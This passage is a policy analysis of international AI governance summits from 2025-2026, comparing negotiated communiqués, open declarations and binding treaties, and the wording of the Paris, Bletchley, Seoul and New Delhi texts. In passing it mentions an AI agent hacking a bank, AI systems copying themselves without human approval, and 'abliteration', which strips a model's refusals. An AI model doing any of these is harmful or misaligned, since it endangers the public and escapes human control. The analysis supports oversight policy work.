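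Canada used a similar method at Kananaskis in June 2025. It issued a chair's summary, and the leaders agreed on short joint statements on particular subjects, including critical minerals, wildfires and AI. The AI statement dealt mainly with economic growth and helping governments and small businesses adopt AI. The leaders issued no joint statement on the war in Ukraine, but Canada covered the war in its summary.

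The G7 has replaced one long negotiation with several short ones. This makes a public collapse less likely, because a disagreement over Ukraine can no longer block agreement on wildfires. It also lets leaders leave out the subjects they disagree on most. If future AI summits followed this model, governments might agree on a text about training civil servants and cover the control of frontier models only in the chair's summary.

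At Evian in June 2026, the leaders' discussion with the heads of AI companies was closer to the kind of conversation Giscard had wanted. But Macron still wanted signatures on the Paris declaration that November, even though he had told journalists in 2019 that communiqués went unread.

### Bridgetown

Of the AI summits, the Bridgetown meeting of 23 November 2026 came closest to doing without a negotiated text. A week earlier, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy who helped to organise it, said in an interview with the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that he wanted international cooperation to make national approaches to AI stronger and more compatible "without imposing a single model". Governments would make different choices, but they could still share some basic terms, compare test results and tell one another about serious incidents.

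Gill called the meeting "one step in a continuing process". He pointed to three occasions in 2027 when governments could turn common ideas into action: a UN dialogue on AI governance in New York in May, an AI summit in Switzerland in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in December. He seems to have thought it was too early for a negotiated text, which is a weaker claim than saying a text would have spoiled the discussion.

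He also wanted a wider discussion of safety than the large AI powers usually have. He told Goldberg that risks can arise wherever people use AI without adequate safeguards, and that the countries most exposed should help shape the response. Many of these countries have little capacity of their own. Gill cited World Bank figures, reported by Global Issues, showing that high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

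The organisers held one roundtable on managing risk and another on access to AI, inclusion and language. If delegations had been negotiating a text, they would probably have argued over how much space to give each subject, as rich and poor countries often do. At Bridgetown, they could discuss both without having to settle that question. The organisers did, however, exclude military uses of AI from the agenda.

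The format also made it easier for governments to attend. A government that dislikes a text may stay away to avoid publicly refusing it, but it loses little by sending someone to a meeting without one. Global Issues reported before the summit that the United States would send a senior diplomat and that Chinese experts were expected. Neither country had been on the first list of signatories in Paris two weeks earlier.

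Speakers made some unusually direct demands. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wanted a "kill switch" so her government could cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes her as saying this had to be "a condition of the sale". A text that needed American approval would probably contain neither demand.

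But Mottley made these remarks in a public conversation with Guterres, which the UN broadcast, so we can learn little from Bridgetown about the benefits of privacy. It also wasn't a small gathering of leaders. Global Issues gave an expected attendance of about 150, while Berliner Zeitung cited a UN figure of more than 250. Macron and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took part by video message.

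The hosts published their own text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. In it, they asked governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres also called on UN member states to develop a common framework for managing AI risk within a year. Mottley told reporters that participants had urged support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control. Since no participant had to approve a text, outsiders cannot tell how many held that view, or how strongly.

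Berliner Zeitung found no official list of states that endorsed the Call and no evidence of a commitment from the United States or China. Guterres had proposed a global fund for AI capacity with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the hosts named no donors. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to ask governments to fund it and remind them of the one-year deadline.

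A negotiated text might not have raised more money, since governments often sign texts that don't commit them to a specific sum. It would at least have shown which governments accepted the request.

### The Washington summit of September 2026

A private meeting between the two leading AI powers is a better test of meeting without a negotiated text. Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026 for talks with Trump. Kelly and colleagues noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments published separate readouts, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted their AI passages side by side.

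| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
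| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Trump prefers to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese government kept using "AI" in its own account. Although the difference matters little for safety, it shows how each government adapted the same result for its own public.

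Otherwise the two passages describe the same two measures in the same order and in nearly the same words, so officials probably compared drafts. If they did, the Washington readouts were in effect a short negotiated text that each government published separately.

At the Washington summit, as at Rambouillet, the leaders endorsed a result that officials had already prepared. Chow reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to start AI safety talks when they met in Beijing in May. The first session took place shortly before the Washington summit, during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired it. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two delegations agreed there on a channel for major AI incidents. Kelly and colleagues also noted that American officials had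 announced plans for an incident line before the two leaders met.

The leaders also used working groups. According to CBS News, analysts valued the summit partly because it set up groups that could keep disputes from escalating. Trump and Xi agreed to speed up work on a memorandum about communication between their armed forces in a crisis. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that defence officials from both countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November as a working group on the subject. This was one of the summit's few visible results, and it depended on the kind of formal group that supporters of pure conversation want to leave out.

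Trump set narrow limits on cooperation. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American AI work to China while his country was ahead. Better conversation would not remove the conflict between safety and competition. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both governments wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI as a means of competing, which made bold joint action very difficult.

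Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, judged that the summit had achieved little on AI. He doubted the incident channel would be useful, because China finds it hard to share information and communicate during crises. In August 2022, for example, China suspended a military hotline with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Still, in a War on the Rocks article with Cooper, Bresnick wrote that neither government wanted to slow development, and that the best available outcome was for each to understand the other's position better. The two governments could reach that understanding at a meeting without a communiqué.

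### Shenzhen and the November dialogue

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the presidents talked for longer than planned and had an impromptu lunch that kept the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, waiting. Supporters of informal summits could cite this as a strong example of leaders putting conversation ahead of the timetable.

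Within two days, the public had three versions of what the leaders had agreed on AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carried the Chinese account, in which Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The White House had not yet published its own account when RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026) reported on the meeting.

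Bessent gave a much more specific version on 20 November, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not explain what these would be or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

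All three accounts could be true. Xi may have spoken in general terms in one part of the conversation and accepted a military limit in another. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contained the military understanding. volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that the Chinese foreign ministry had mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It also raised the question of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. So a Chinese officer could not learn from his own government's account what Xi had promised.

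Reports also differed on the timing of the next AI dialogue. The Straits Times had presented Shenzhen as the setting for AI safety talks, but UDN reported that both sides had confirmed a separate session for 27 November. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri still expected the dialogue that month and suggested that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. By 4 December neither government appeared to have published an account of the session, so it is unclear whether it took place or whether officials have opened the incident channel.

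### Whether a shared text would have helped

Shenzhen illustrates the main objection to this kind of summit. When leaders agree on no wording, each government can describe the meeting differently, and officials on both sides must guess what to carry out. This uncertainty is especially dangerous for military AI. If Washington believes China has accepted a limit and China does not think it has, Washington may relax precautions it still needs.

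Supporters reply, with good reason, that governments can hide the same disagreement inside a joint text. The United States and China did so in 1979, when they established diplomatic relations. In the English version of their communiqué, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese version uses a verb that can also mean "recognises", which would be a much larger concession. Both governments approved the document, and they have disagreed about its meaning ever since.

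The Washington readouts have a similar weakness despite their matching language. Both governments promised a channel for "incidents", but neither readout defined the word. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the channel would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. The two governments could give opposite answers to these questions without contradicting anything they published in September.

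The reply is less convincing for Shenzhen. A vague joint sentence on military AI would have left room to dispute what counted as a "major" operation, but it would still have established that China had accepted some limit on military systems, which the public record does not show.

Two leaders can agree on a specific commitment without a full communiqué. When Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima in November 2024, their governments published separate accounts of the meeting, but both included the commitment that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials needed to agree on only one sentence, which left the leaders free to talk for the rest of the meeting.

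## The case for a text that only the willing sign, and the case for binding rules

A host can also invite only the willing to sign a text and leave it open for others to join, as France did in Paris in November 2026. Supporters of this method want written promises, as supporters of a communiqué do, but they think waiting for everyone to agree is not worth it. Advocates of binding rules object that a voluntary promise is too weak whoever signs it.

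### Why start with a small group

A communiqué needs every government's agreement, so the most reluctant one limits how much the text can promise. With an open text, governments that find the wording too strong can decline to sign, and the rest can promise more. At the Nuclear Security Summits, groups of countries made extra pledges this way alongside a more cautious communiqué.

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) models agreements that grow in stages. It finds that a group can reach deeper cooperation if it starts with the keenest states and admits others later, because less willing states help to set the terms if they join at the outset. For AI, the argument works only if the important outsiders eventually want to join.

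A few companies train the most capable models, which gives hosts a reason to seek their signatures too. Only the developer can report what a model did in internal testing or switch it off during training. A chief executive can order changes to these practices without the law a prime minister would need. Some executives have asked for an international arrangement. At the G7 meeting in Evian in June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a forum to set globally accepted testing standards and said governments should not leave AI safety to the companies, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026).

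### What the Paris signatories promised

The Paris declaration is the fullest example of this approach in AI so far. How much each signatory promised depends on the verbs. A company that "commits to" an action has made a promise that outsiders can hold it to, while one that only "recognizes the value of" that action has expressed an opinion. The table sorts the main passages in the version that Government.nl published.

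| Subject | Who speaks | Verb | A promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Policy makers, researchers and developers | "are committed to establishing" | Yes |
| Publishing non-sensitive findings and creating a public repository | All signatories | "agree to publish" | Yes |
| Following safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | All signatories | "commit to ensure strict compliance" | Yes, where standards exist |
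| Clarifying who is legally responsible for large-scale damage | Policy makers | "recognize the need" | No |
| Disclosing capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | Yes |
| Supporting evaluation by independent experts | Developers | "commit to" support, "where appropriate" | Heavily qualified |
| Mechanisms to shut down models | Developers | "commit to implement" | Yes |
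| Dangers of removing a model's safeguards | Developers | "acknowledge the risk" | No |
| Continuous risk management and real-time monitoring inside companies | Developers | "recognize the importance" | No |
| Stronger reporting of serious incidents | All signatories | "recognize the value of" | No |
| Secure channels for whistleblowers | Policy makers | "commit to offer" | Yes |

The shutdown promise is probably the most useful of these. It covers training and internal use as well as released products, so it applies to a model that starts to misbehave before release. But the signatories did not say when a company must shut a model down, or give anyone outside the company the right to demand it. They also limited the promise to operations within the developer's control. That leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

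The passage on removing safeguards is also cautious because of open-weight models. In it, the developers acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a technique that alters a model's internal workings so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but they promised nothing specific about it. Two signatories, Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, publish the weights of some of their models, and a third, Hugging Face, runs the main website for sharing them.

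The developers agreed to support independent outside testers "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives a few outsiders limited access could keep this promise without changing anything. The industry seems willing to accept more in the narrower field of child safety. Macron announced that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic would commit to independent audits before making models available to children (ABC Color, *Macron pide prohibir "ciertos usos" de la IA*, 2026). That commitment was part of a separate child safety charter, due for adoption at the Paris Peace Forum that week.

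The signatories promised to comply with national safety standards, and accepted oversight by national authorities and evaluation by independent third parties. How much this promise binds them depends on the country. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents, so a company that promises to obey it adds little to its legal duties. In a country without such standards, the promise requires nothing until the government writes some.

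The commitment on incident reporting is weaker than some accounts of the meeting suggested. Policy makers, researchers and developers made a general commitment to information sharing and early warning. In the more detailed passage, they only recognised the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about them. They also saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but did not commit to creating a mechanism or studying one. On liability, ABC Color wrote that policy makers had committed to clarifying responsibility for large-scale harm, including harm across borders, but they had only recognised the need to do so.

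The signatories also set no deadlines. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions, and the declaration has neither. It names no secretariat to write the common framework and sets no date to review progress. The public repository is the easiest promise to check, because it will either exist or not, but without a deadline a signatory can always say that the work is under way.

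Critics have focused on the lack of enforcement. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French AI safety group CeSIA thought the text lacked teeth. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against anything in the statement but objected that no regulators would follow it up.

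### Who signed and who stayed out

Macron did well among the governments that attended the meeting. The French presidency named leaders from eight other countries as participants, and all eight countries are on the Dutch government's list of signatories. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States is the only government from the meeting that is not on the list.

A longer list of parties did not attend the meeting. China was not among the participants that the French presidency named. Nor was any official representative of the European Union, as the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan pointed out, even though the EU writes the common rules for much of the continent. Its absence means that the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act against frontier developers, has not said whether it will use the common framework. The absence does not show that the Commission's president,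 Ursula von der Leyen, opposes international commitments, since she had signed the Norwegian and Finnish call seven weeks earlier.

The most important companies missing from the signatories were Google and Meta, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted. KSAT named ten AI companies whose leaders attended the Evian meeting in June, and all except Google and Meta were on the first list of signatories in Paris. Microsoft and Hugging Face brought the number of companies on that list to ten. The list did not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

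Supporters of open texts expect the list of signatories to grow, and it has grown mainly among governments. By Macron's count, the number of governments had roughly tripled within two weeks, while only one more company had signed. Signing places little burden on most governments, because they have no frontier developer at home and the declaration's heaviest duties fall on developers.

Some governments that signed also want to keep their freedom of action. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported exchanging expertise on evaluation but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews. A common framework would still help if it made test results comparable, but it could not ensure that a model that failed tests in Japan would also be kept off the market in France.

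Google's absence may reflect the particular text more than a refusal to sign anything. On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, Amazon, Nvidia and several Paris signatories attended a reception at Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles for AI, The National reported. One principle is that developers and deployers should share a "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The industry-backed principles are not meant to shape future regulation, which probably makes them easier to support.

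### The Norwegian and Finnish call

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models used the same open format, but its signatories, all political leaders, mostly called on others to act. They wanted companies to adopt transparent safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

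The leaders' boldest request was for UN member states to explore creating an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model crossed an agreed capability threshold. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Guterres welcomed the proposal the day it was launched. Hindustan Times noted that the leaders had not created an agency or defined the thresholds, so other governments would have to negotiate both.

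The demands became milder between the Call and the Paris declaration, once companies were signing. The Call makes testing before release mandatory and proposes a new institution. In the Paris declaration, the signatories support evaluation where appropriate and, instead of an institution, may explore whether a mechanism would be useful. But leaders who signed the Call took on hardly any duties, while the Paris signatories made several promises about their own conduct, which gives outsiders more to check.

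The two groups overlap only partly. Of the first six governments to sign in Paris, all but France had been among the first supporters of the Call. But 15 of the 20 countries that launched the Call, including Germany, Australia, Singapore and Spain, do not appear on the Dutch list for Paris. The French presidency did not name them as participants, so they may not have been invited, and some may have signed since. The Paris signatories also cited the Call as part of the groundwork for their own text, which suggests that they saw it as supporting their own effort.

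### Making signature a condition of market access

At Bridgetown, Macron proposed closing markets to companies that reject the Paris principles, which would make it costly to stay out. The Ukrainian magazine Focus quotes him making a similar argument, that AI should undergo audits and certification in advance, roughly as toys do. In the EU, a manufacturer must show that a toy meets safety requirements before selling it.

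Economists have studied this kind of pressure in climate policy. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, simulated groups of countries that cut their emissions and charged a tariff on imports from countries outside the group. Without the tariff, countries did better by staying out and benefiting from others' cuts, so no large group held together. A fairly small tariff was enough to make joining the better choice. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, creates the same incentive in practice by barring its members from trading the restricted chemicals with non-members.

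Macron would need the EU to write the rule into law, because France belongs to the EU's single market and cannot easily exclude a product on its own. The EU institutions' absence from the Paris meeting is therefore a practical problem as well as an embarrassment. According to ABC Color, he said France would promote European regulation and try to extend companies' commitments to the United States, Canada and other countries, but he was talking about the rules for children.

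If officials turned the declaration into a condition of sale, they would also have to replace its vague phrases with definite requirements. A regulator can check whether a company has installed a shutdown mechanism, but it cannot easily check whether the company has supported evaluation "as appropriate". Some of the present signatories might then object to the revised text.

It is also unclear how credibly Europe could threaten to ban AI models. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company took them offline to comply. KSAT reported that Macron urged the United States not to keep its best AI to itself. A government asking for access to a product is in a poor position to threaten to ban it. The episode also shows that an American company might be unable to keep a commitment it signs in Paris, since the US government could stop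 it from giving foreign evaluators the access it had promised.

### The case for law in place of voluntary texts

Advocates of binding rules agree that a willing group can move quickly, but they doubt that speed matters much if a company can break its promise without penalty. Voluntary texts can also delay legislation. A minister who has just announced commitments is under less pressure to introduce a bill, and companies can argue that parliament should wait to see how the commitments work.

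Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, holds a moderate version of this position. He told AFP after the New Delhi summit that its commitments were "not completely inconsequential", and that it mattered most that there were any at all. But he wanted countries to build on them with "binding legal commitments" to protect people from unacceptable risks, Free Malaysia Today reported.

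Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was harsher about the same declaration. She called it "another round of generic voluntary promises" and thought the wide support for it, especially from the United States, showed that the industry approved of its agenda. This criticism applies less to Paris, where the United States did not sign. Still, a drawback of including companies is that a document that needs their signatures can contain only what they will accept.

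Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch said that politicians were losing control of the firms that make AI and mistook this for losing control of a technology, according to cash.ch. He wants governments to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking. This approach depends on courts accepting that a developer is responsible when its system breaks into a computer without being instructed to.

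Others want new international law. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025, asked governments to agree on what AI systems must never do and what people must never use them for. Its suggested prohibitions included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and allowing systems to copy themselves without human approval. CeSIA and Russell's research centre were among its organisers. According to *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again*, a petition from before the New Delhi summit, twelve Nobel laureates and hundreds of experts favoured such an agreement, and more than 100 British parliamentarians supported binding rules for the most powerful systems.

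Red lines are attractive because governments would only have to agree on a few outcomes that none of them wants, rather than on a full system of regulation. However, a ban on self-copying needs a definition of self-copying and some way to detect it, and experts can sign an appeal without settling either. The organisers asked for an agreement by the end of 2026, but governments had not reached one by 4 December.

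### Whether binding talks would lose the main powers

Opponents of binding rules usually reply that treaty negotiations take too long and that the countries that matter most would walk out. The United States says it rejects global governance of AI altogether. China is unlikely to open its leading laboratories to foreign inspectors if American ones remain closed. A treaty without either country would bind many governments that have no frontier developers to regulate.

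One AI treaty already exists, and its history supports only part of this reply. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, began negotiating a convention on AI in 2022 and adopted it in May 2024. By 11 February 2025 it had 13 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Canada and Japan signed that day on the margins of the Paris summit, whose voluntary statement the United States refused to support. The United States has therefore been willing to sign a binding text, though it did so under the Biden administration, and the convention binds only countries that ratify it.

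To get that breadth, the negotiators let each country decide how to apply the convention to private companies and did not require any country to apply it to national security. The convention also deals more with human rights and democracy than with loss of control over frontier models. So after two years of work, the treaty has some of the same loopholes that critics find in voluntary texts.

A treaty can move faster if its supporters don't wait for the great powers. In October 1996, Canada invited governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel landmines, and 122 countries signed one in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China did not join. This weakens the claim that negotiating binding rules must be slow, but it confirms that a quick treaty may have to do without the countries whose conduct matters most.

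The two camps could therefore work together. A willing group can promise to pass similar laws, and each law would bind every company that sells in that country, wherever its head office is. The British government seems to be considering something similar. The National reported that Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to build a regulatory "coalition of the willing", and that Prime Minister Andy Burnham would outline his ideas at the G20 meeting in Florida in December 2026. If he succeeds, the Paris declaration will look like the first stage that Russell described, but if its signatories are still working only on voluntary frameworks a year or two from now, it will look more like a delay.

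### How to tell whether the absences are fatal

A voluntary agreement tends to attract those who already behave well or have nothing to regulate. The developer most likely to cut corners has the strongest reason to stay out. If that developer then gains customers by releasing models sooner, the companies that signed will come under pressure to relax their own practices and could end up breaking their promise.

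The Paris coalition is less exposed to this danger than a list of its governments suggests. The US government is not in the coalition, but the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed for themselves, so the declaration still covers some of the most advanced developers. Neither the Chinese government nor any Chinese developer was on the early lists of signatories.

Countries sometimes follow rules they have not signed. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but for long periods it neither exported landmines nor used them on a large scale. An outsider can also damage a treaty's coalition. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty, citing the military threat from Russia. Finland, which helped to launch the Call for Control a year later, had concluded that it could not accept a restraint that Russia did not share.

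For AI, the most encouraging evidence would be Google, Meta or a Chinese developer publishing test results in the Paris format without signing, perhaps because customers or insurers had begun to expect it. Another good sign would be American and Chinese officials adopting similar tests through their own dialogue. The missing signatures would look fatal if a signatory skipped an evaluation and blamed a competitor that hadn't signed, or if serious incidents came mainly from developers that had promised nothing. Less than a month after the declaration, it is too early to establish either pattern, and outsiders will be able to look for one only if the signatories publish their findings as agreed.

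## How compromise shapes the wording

In a consensus text, the most reluctant government limits how strong each sentence can be, unless the others offer it something in return. Critics of communiqués therefore conclude that a text everyone can accept is hardly worth signing. The declarations from Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi allow a rough test of this claim, because they cover some of the same matters but range from 11 signatories to 89.

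### How negotiators weaken a sentence

Suppose a draft reads, "We commit to require safety tests before the release of frontier models." A government that does not want to regulate its companies will object to "require", and probably to "commit". The sherpas can usually keep the sentence by choosing a milder verb. Several verbs are weaker than "commit", which makes a promise, but stronger than "recognise", which only states an opinion. Governments that "resolve" to do something declare an intention, and those that "support" or "welcome" a policy approve of it without promising anything. Governments that "take note" of a document acknowledge only that it exists. The UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that in its own resolutions this phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval.

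Negotiators can also keep a strong verb and add a qualifier. At Bletchley, according to the text published by the UK government, the signatories resolved to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. The qualifier applies only to "act", so apparently every government could accept a duty to study the risks, but some wanted to decide for themselves whether to act on them.

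References to national law serve a similar purpose. The Bletchley signatories promised to build risk-based policies, while recognising that these might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". A minister can cite this wording to parliament as proof that the government has not agreed to change any law.

The label "voluntary and non-binding" has a political purpose, which is to reassure companies and legislators at home that no one will later treat an initiative as an obligation. It has no legal effect on a declaration that is already non-binding.

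A reluctant government can be persuaded to accept an unwelcome promise if it gains something elsewhere in the bargain, as three governments each did at Bonn in 1978. AI negotiators have fewer such trades available if the text covers only one subject and most participants have no frontier developers to regulate.

### Four texts on the same four matters

The table compares the Bletchley text with the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), which the leaders adopted, and with the later declarations from Paris and New Delhi. The Paris quotations come from a copy of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Council of the European Union, 2025) that EU governments received four days before the summit ended. The New Delhi quotations come from the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India,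 Belgrade, 2026).

| Matter | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul leaders, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "the broad range of risks from AI" | "the risks of AI to information integrity" | "potential security aspects" |
| Testing | "tools for safety testing" as a shared aim | No mention of tests; support for efforts to "create or expand AI safety institutes" | No mention | "tools, benchmarks and best practices" on a voluntary platform |
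| Duties of developers | "a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety of these AI systems" | "the particular responsibility of organizations developing and deploying frontier AI" | "we note the voluntary commitments launched there" | "industry-led voluntary measures" |
| Next steps | "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research" | "nurturing networks between these organizations" | "commitment to initiate a Global Dialogue on AI governance" | "translating these aspirations into concrete actions" |

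The language on severe risks weakened the most. At Bletchley, the signatories said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The leaders who met in Seoul mentioned neither field. In Paris, the only risk the signatories promised to keep addressing was the risk to the integrity of information. The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

The Seoul leaders left tests out of their declaration but supported the institutes that would carry them out. This was arguably a gain, because an institute with staff and a budget can develop new tests as models change. The Paris signatories wrote nothing about tests or institutes. In New Delhi, governments recognised the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of testing tools and technical resources that any country can use. For a ministry with no testing staff, free tools may be more useful than a sentence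 about catastrophic risk.

The wording on developers' duties changed less consistently. The Bletchley signatories encouraged companies to be open about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities". Six months later, 16 companies promised much the same when they signed the Seoul commitments. The leaders in Seoul welcomed their own governments' statement of intent on safety science but only noted the companies' commitments, perhaps because they had not negotiated them. In New Delhi, governments recognised the importance of voluntary measures by industry without naming any. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported that companies there made separate voluntary promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments.

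The Paris statement was the most specific of the four on some next steps, though few of them concerned safety. Its signatories announced a platform for AI projects in the public interest and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They also welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use. In Transformer's *Leaked*, Nick Moës of The Future Society, a research group on AI governance, called this an important step forward, but he also wanted stronger efforts against systemic risks.

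### The American and British refusals in Paris

Transformer published a draft of the Paris statement dated 30 January 2025, ten days after Donald Trump returned to office. Herbie Bradley, who had worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, complained that it contained little except "platitudes" and nothing concrete about technical research or government testing. He predicted that the new US administration would have no interest in signing it. He thought that if the US refused, Britain should strongly consider refusing too.

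The draft hardly changed afterwards. By 7 February, the version sent to EU governments had a different sentence about existing work on AI governance and a footnote limiting the statement to civil uses of AI. The governance sentence changed again before the summit ended. These small edits suggest that France made no serious late attempt to win the American signature by rewriting the text.

The US government did not publicly explain its decision not to sign, according to the Law Gazette. *France’s AI Action Summit*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reported that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. An official from a country that signed also said the language on multilateralism had put the Americans off, according to a press report that Unique Tokens reposted as *US and UK refuse to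 sign summit declaration on AI*. This explanation is consistent with the statement's wording, which lists reinforcing cooperation in international governance as one of six priorities.

The British government gave almost the opposite reason. It said the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address harder questions about national security. It agreed with much of the text and signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it evidently did not share the reported American dislike of environmental language. A spokesperson denied that Britain was following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US," according to BusinessCloud.

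The complaint about security has some basis in the text. The Bletchley signatories had named cyberattacks and biotechnology as areas of special concern, and the Paris statement covers neither. Britain officially objected that the text was too vague, and AI safety campaigners also saw it that way. CSIS reported that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, had urged countries not to sign for a similar reason.

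However, ministers never said publicly what wording would have satisfied them. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told the BBC that he found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). A written answer in February repeated the spokesperson's two reasons (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In April, Baroness Kramer asked in the House of Lords which words the government had wanted to remove, though the government's own account suggests that it more likely objected to what the text left out. Lord Vallance, the science minister, promised to write to her with the "precise details" (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2025). In July, a letter from Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, gave the same two reasons in answer to another peer's question,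 again without naming a passage.

There is also some evidence against the official explanation. The report reposted by Unique Tokens quotes a person close to the British government who called the wording "too restrictive". The government's repeated statements should count for more than one anonymous remark. But a year later Britain signed the New Delhi Declaration, which contains nothing on global governance and only general remarks on security. If clarity was a firm condition in Paris, the government seems to have dropped it by then.

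France would have struggled to satisfy both the United States and the United Kingdom. It could have removed the references to diversity for Washington and added a paragraph on cyberattacks for London. Governance was harder, because the British wanted clearer language on it and the Americans apparently wanted the text to avoid it. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, reported that several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused to sign. Their reasons would help show whether more of them objected to the statement's ambition or to its vagueness.

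### What the United States could sign in New Delhi

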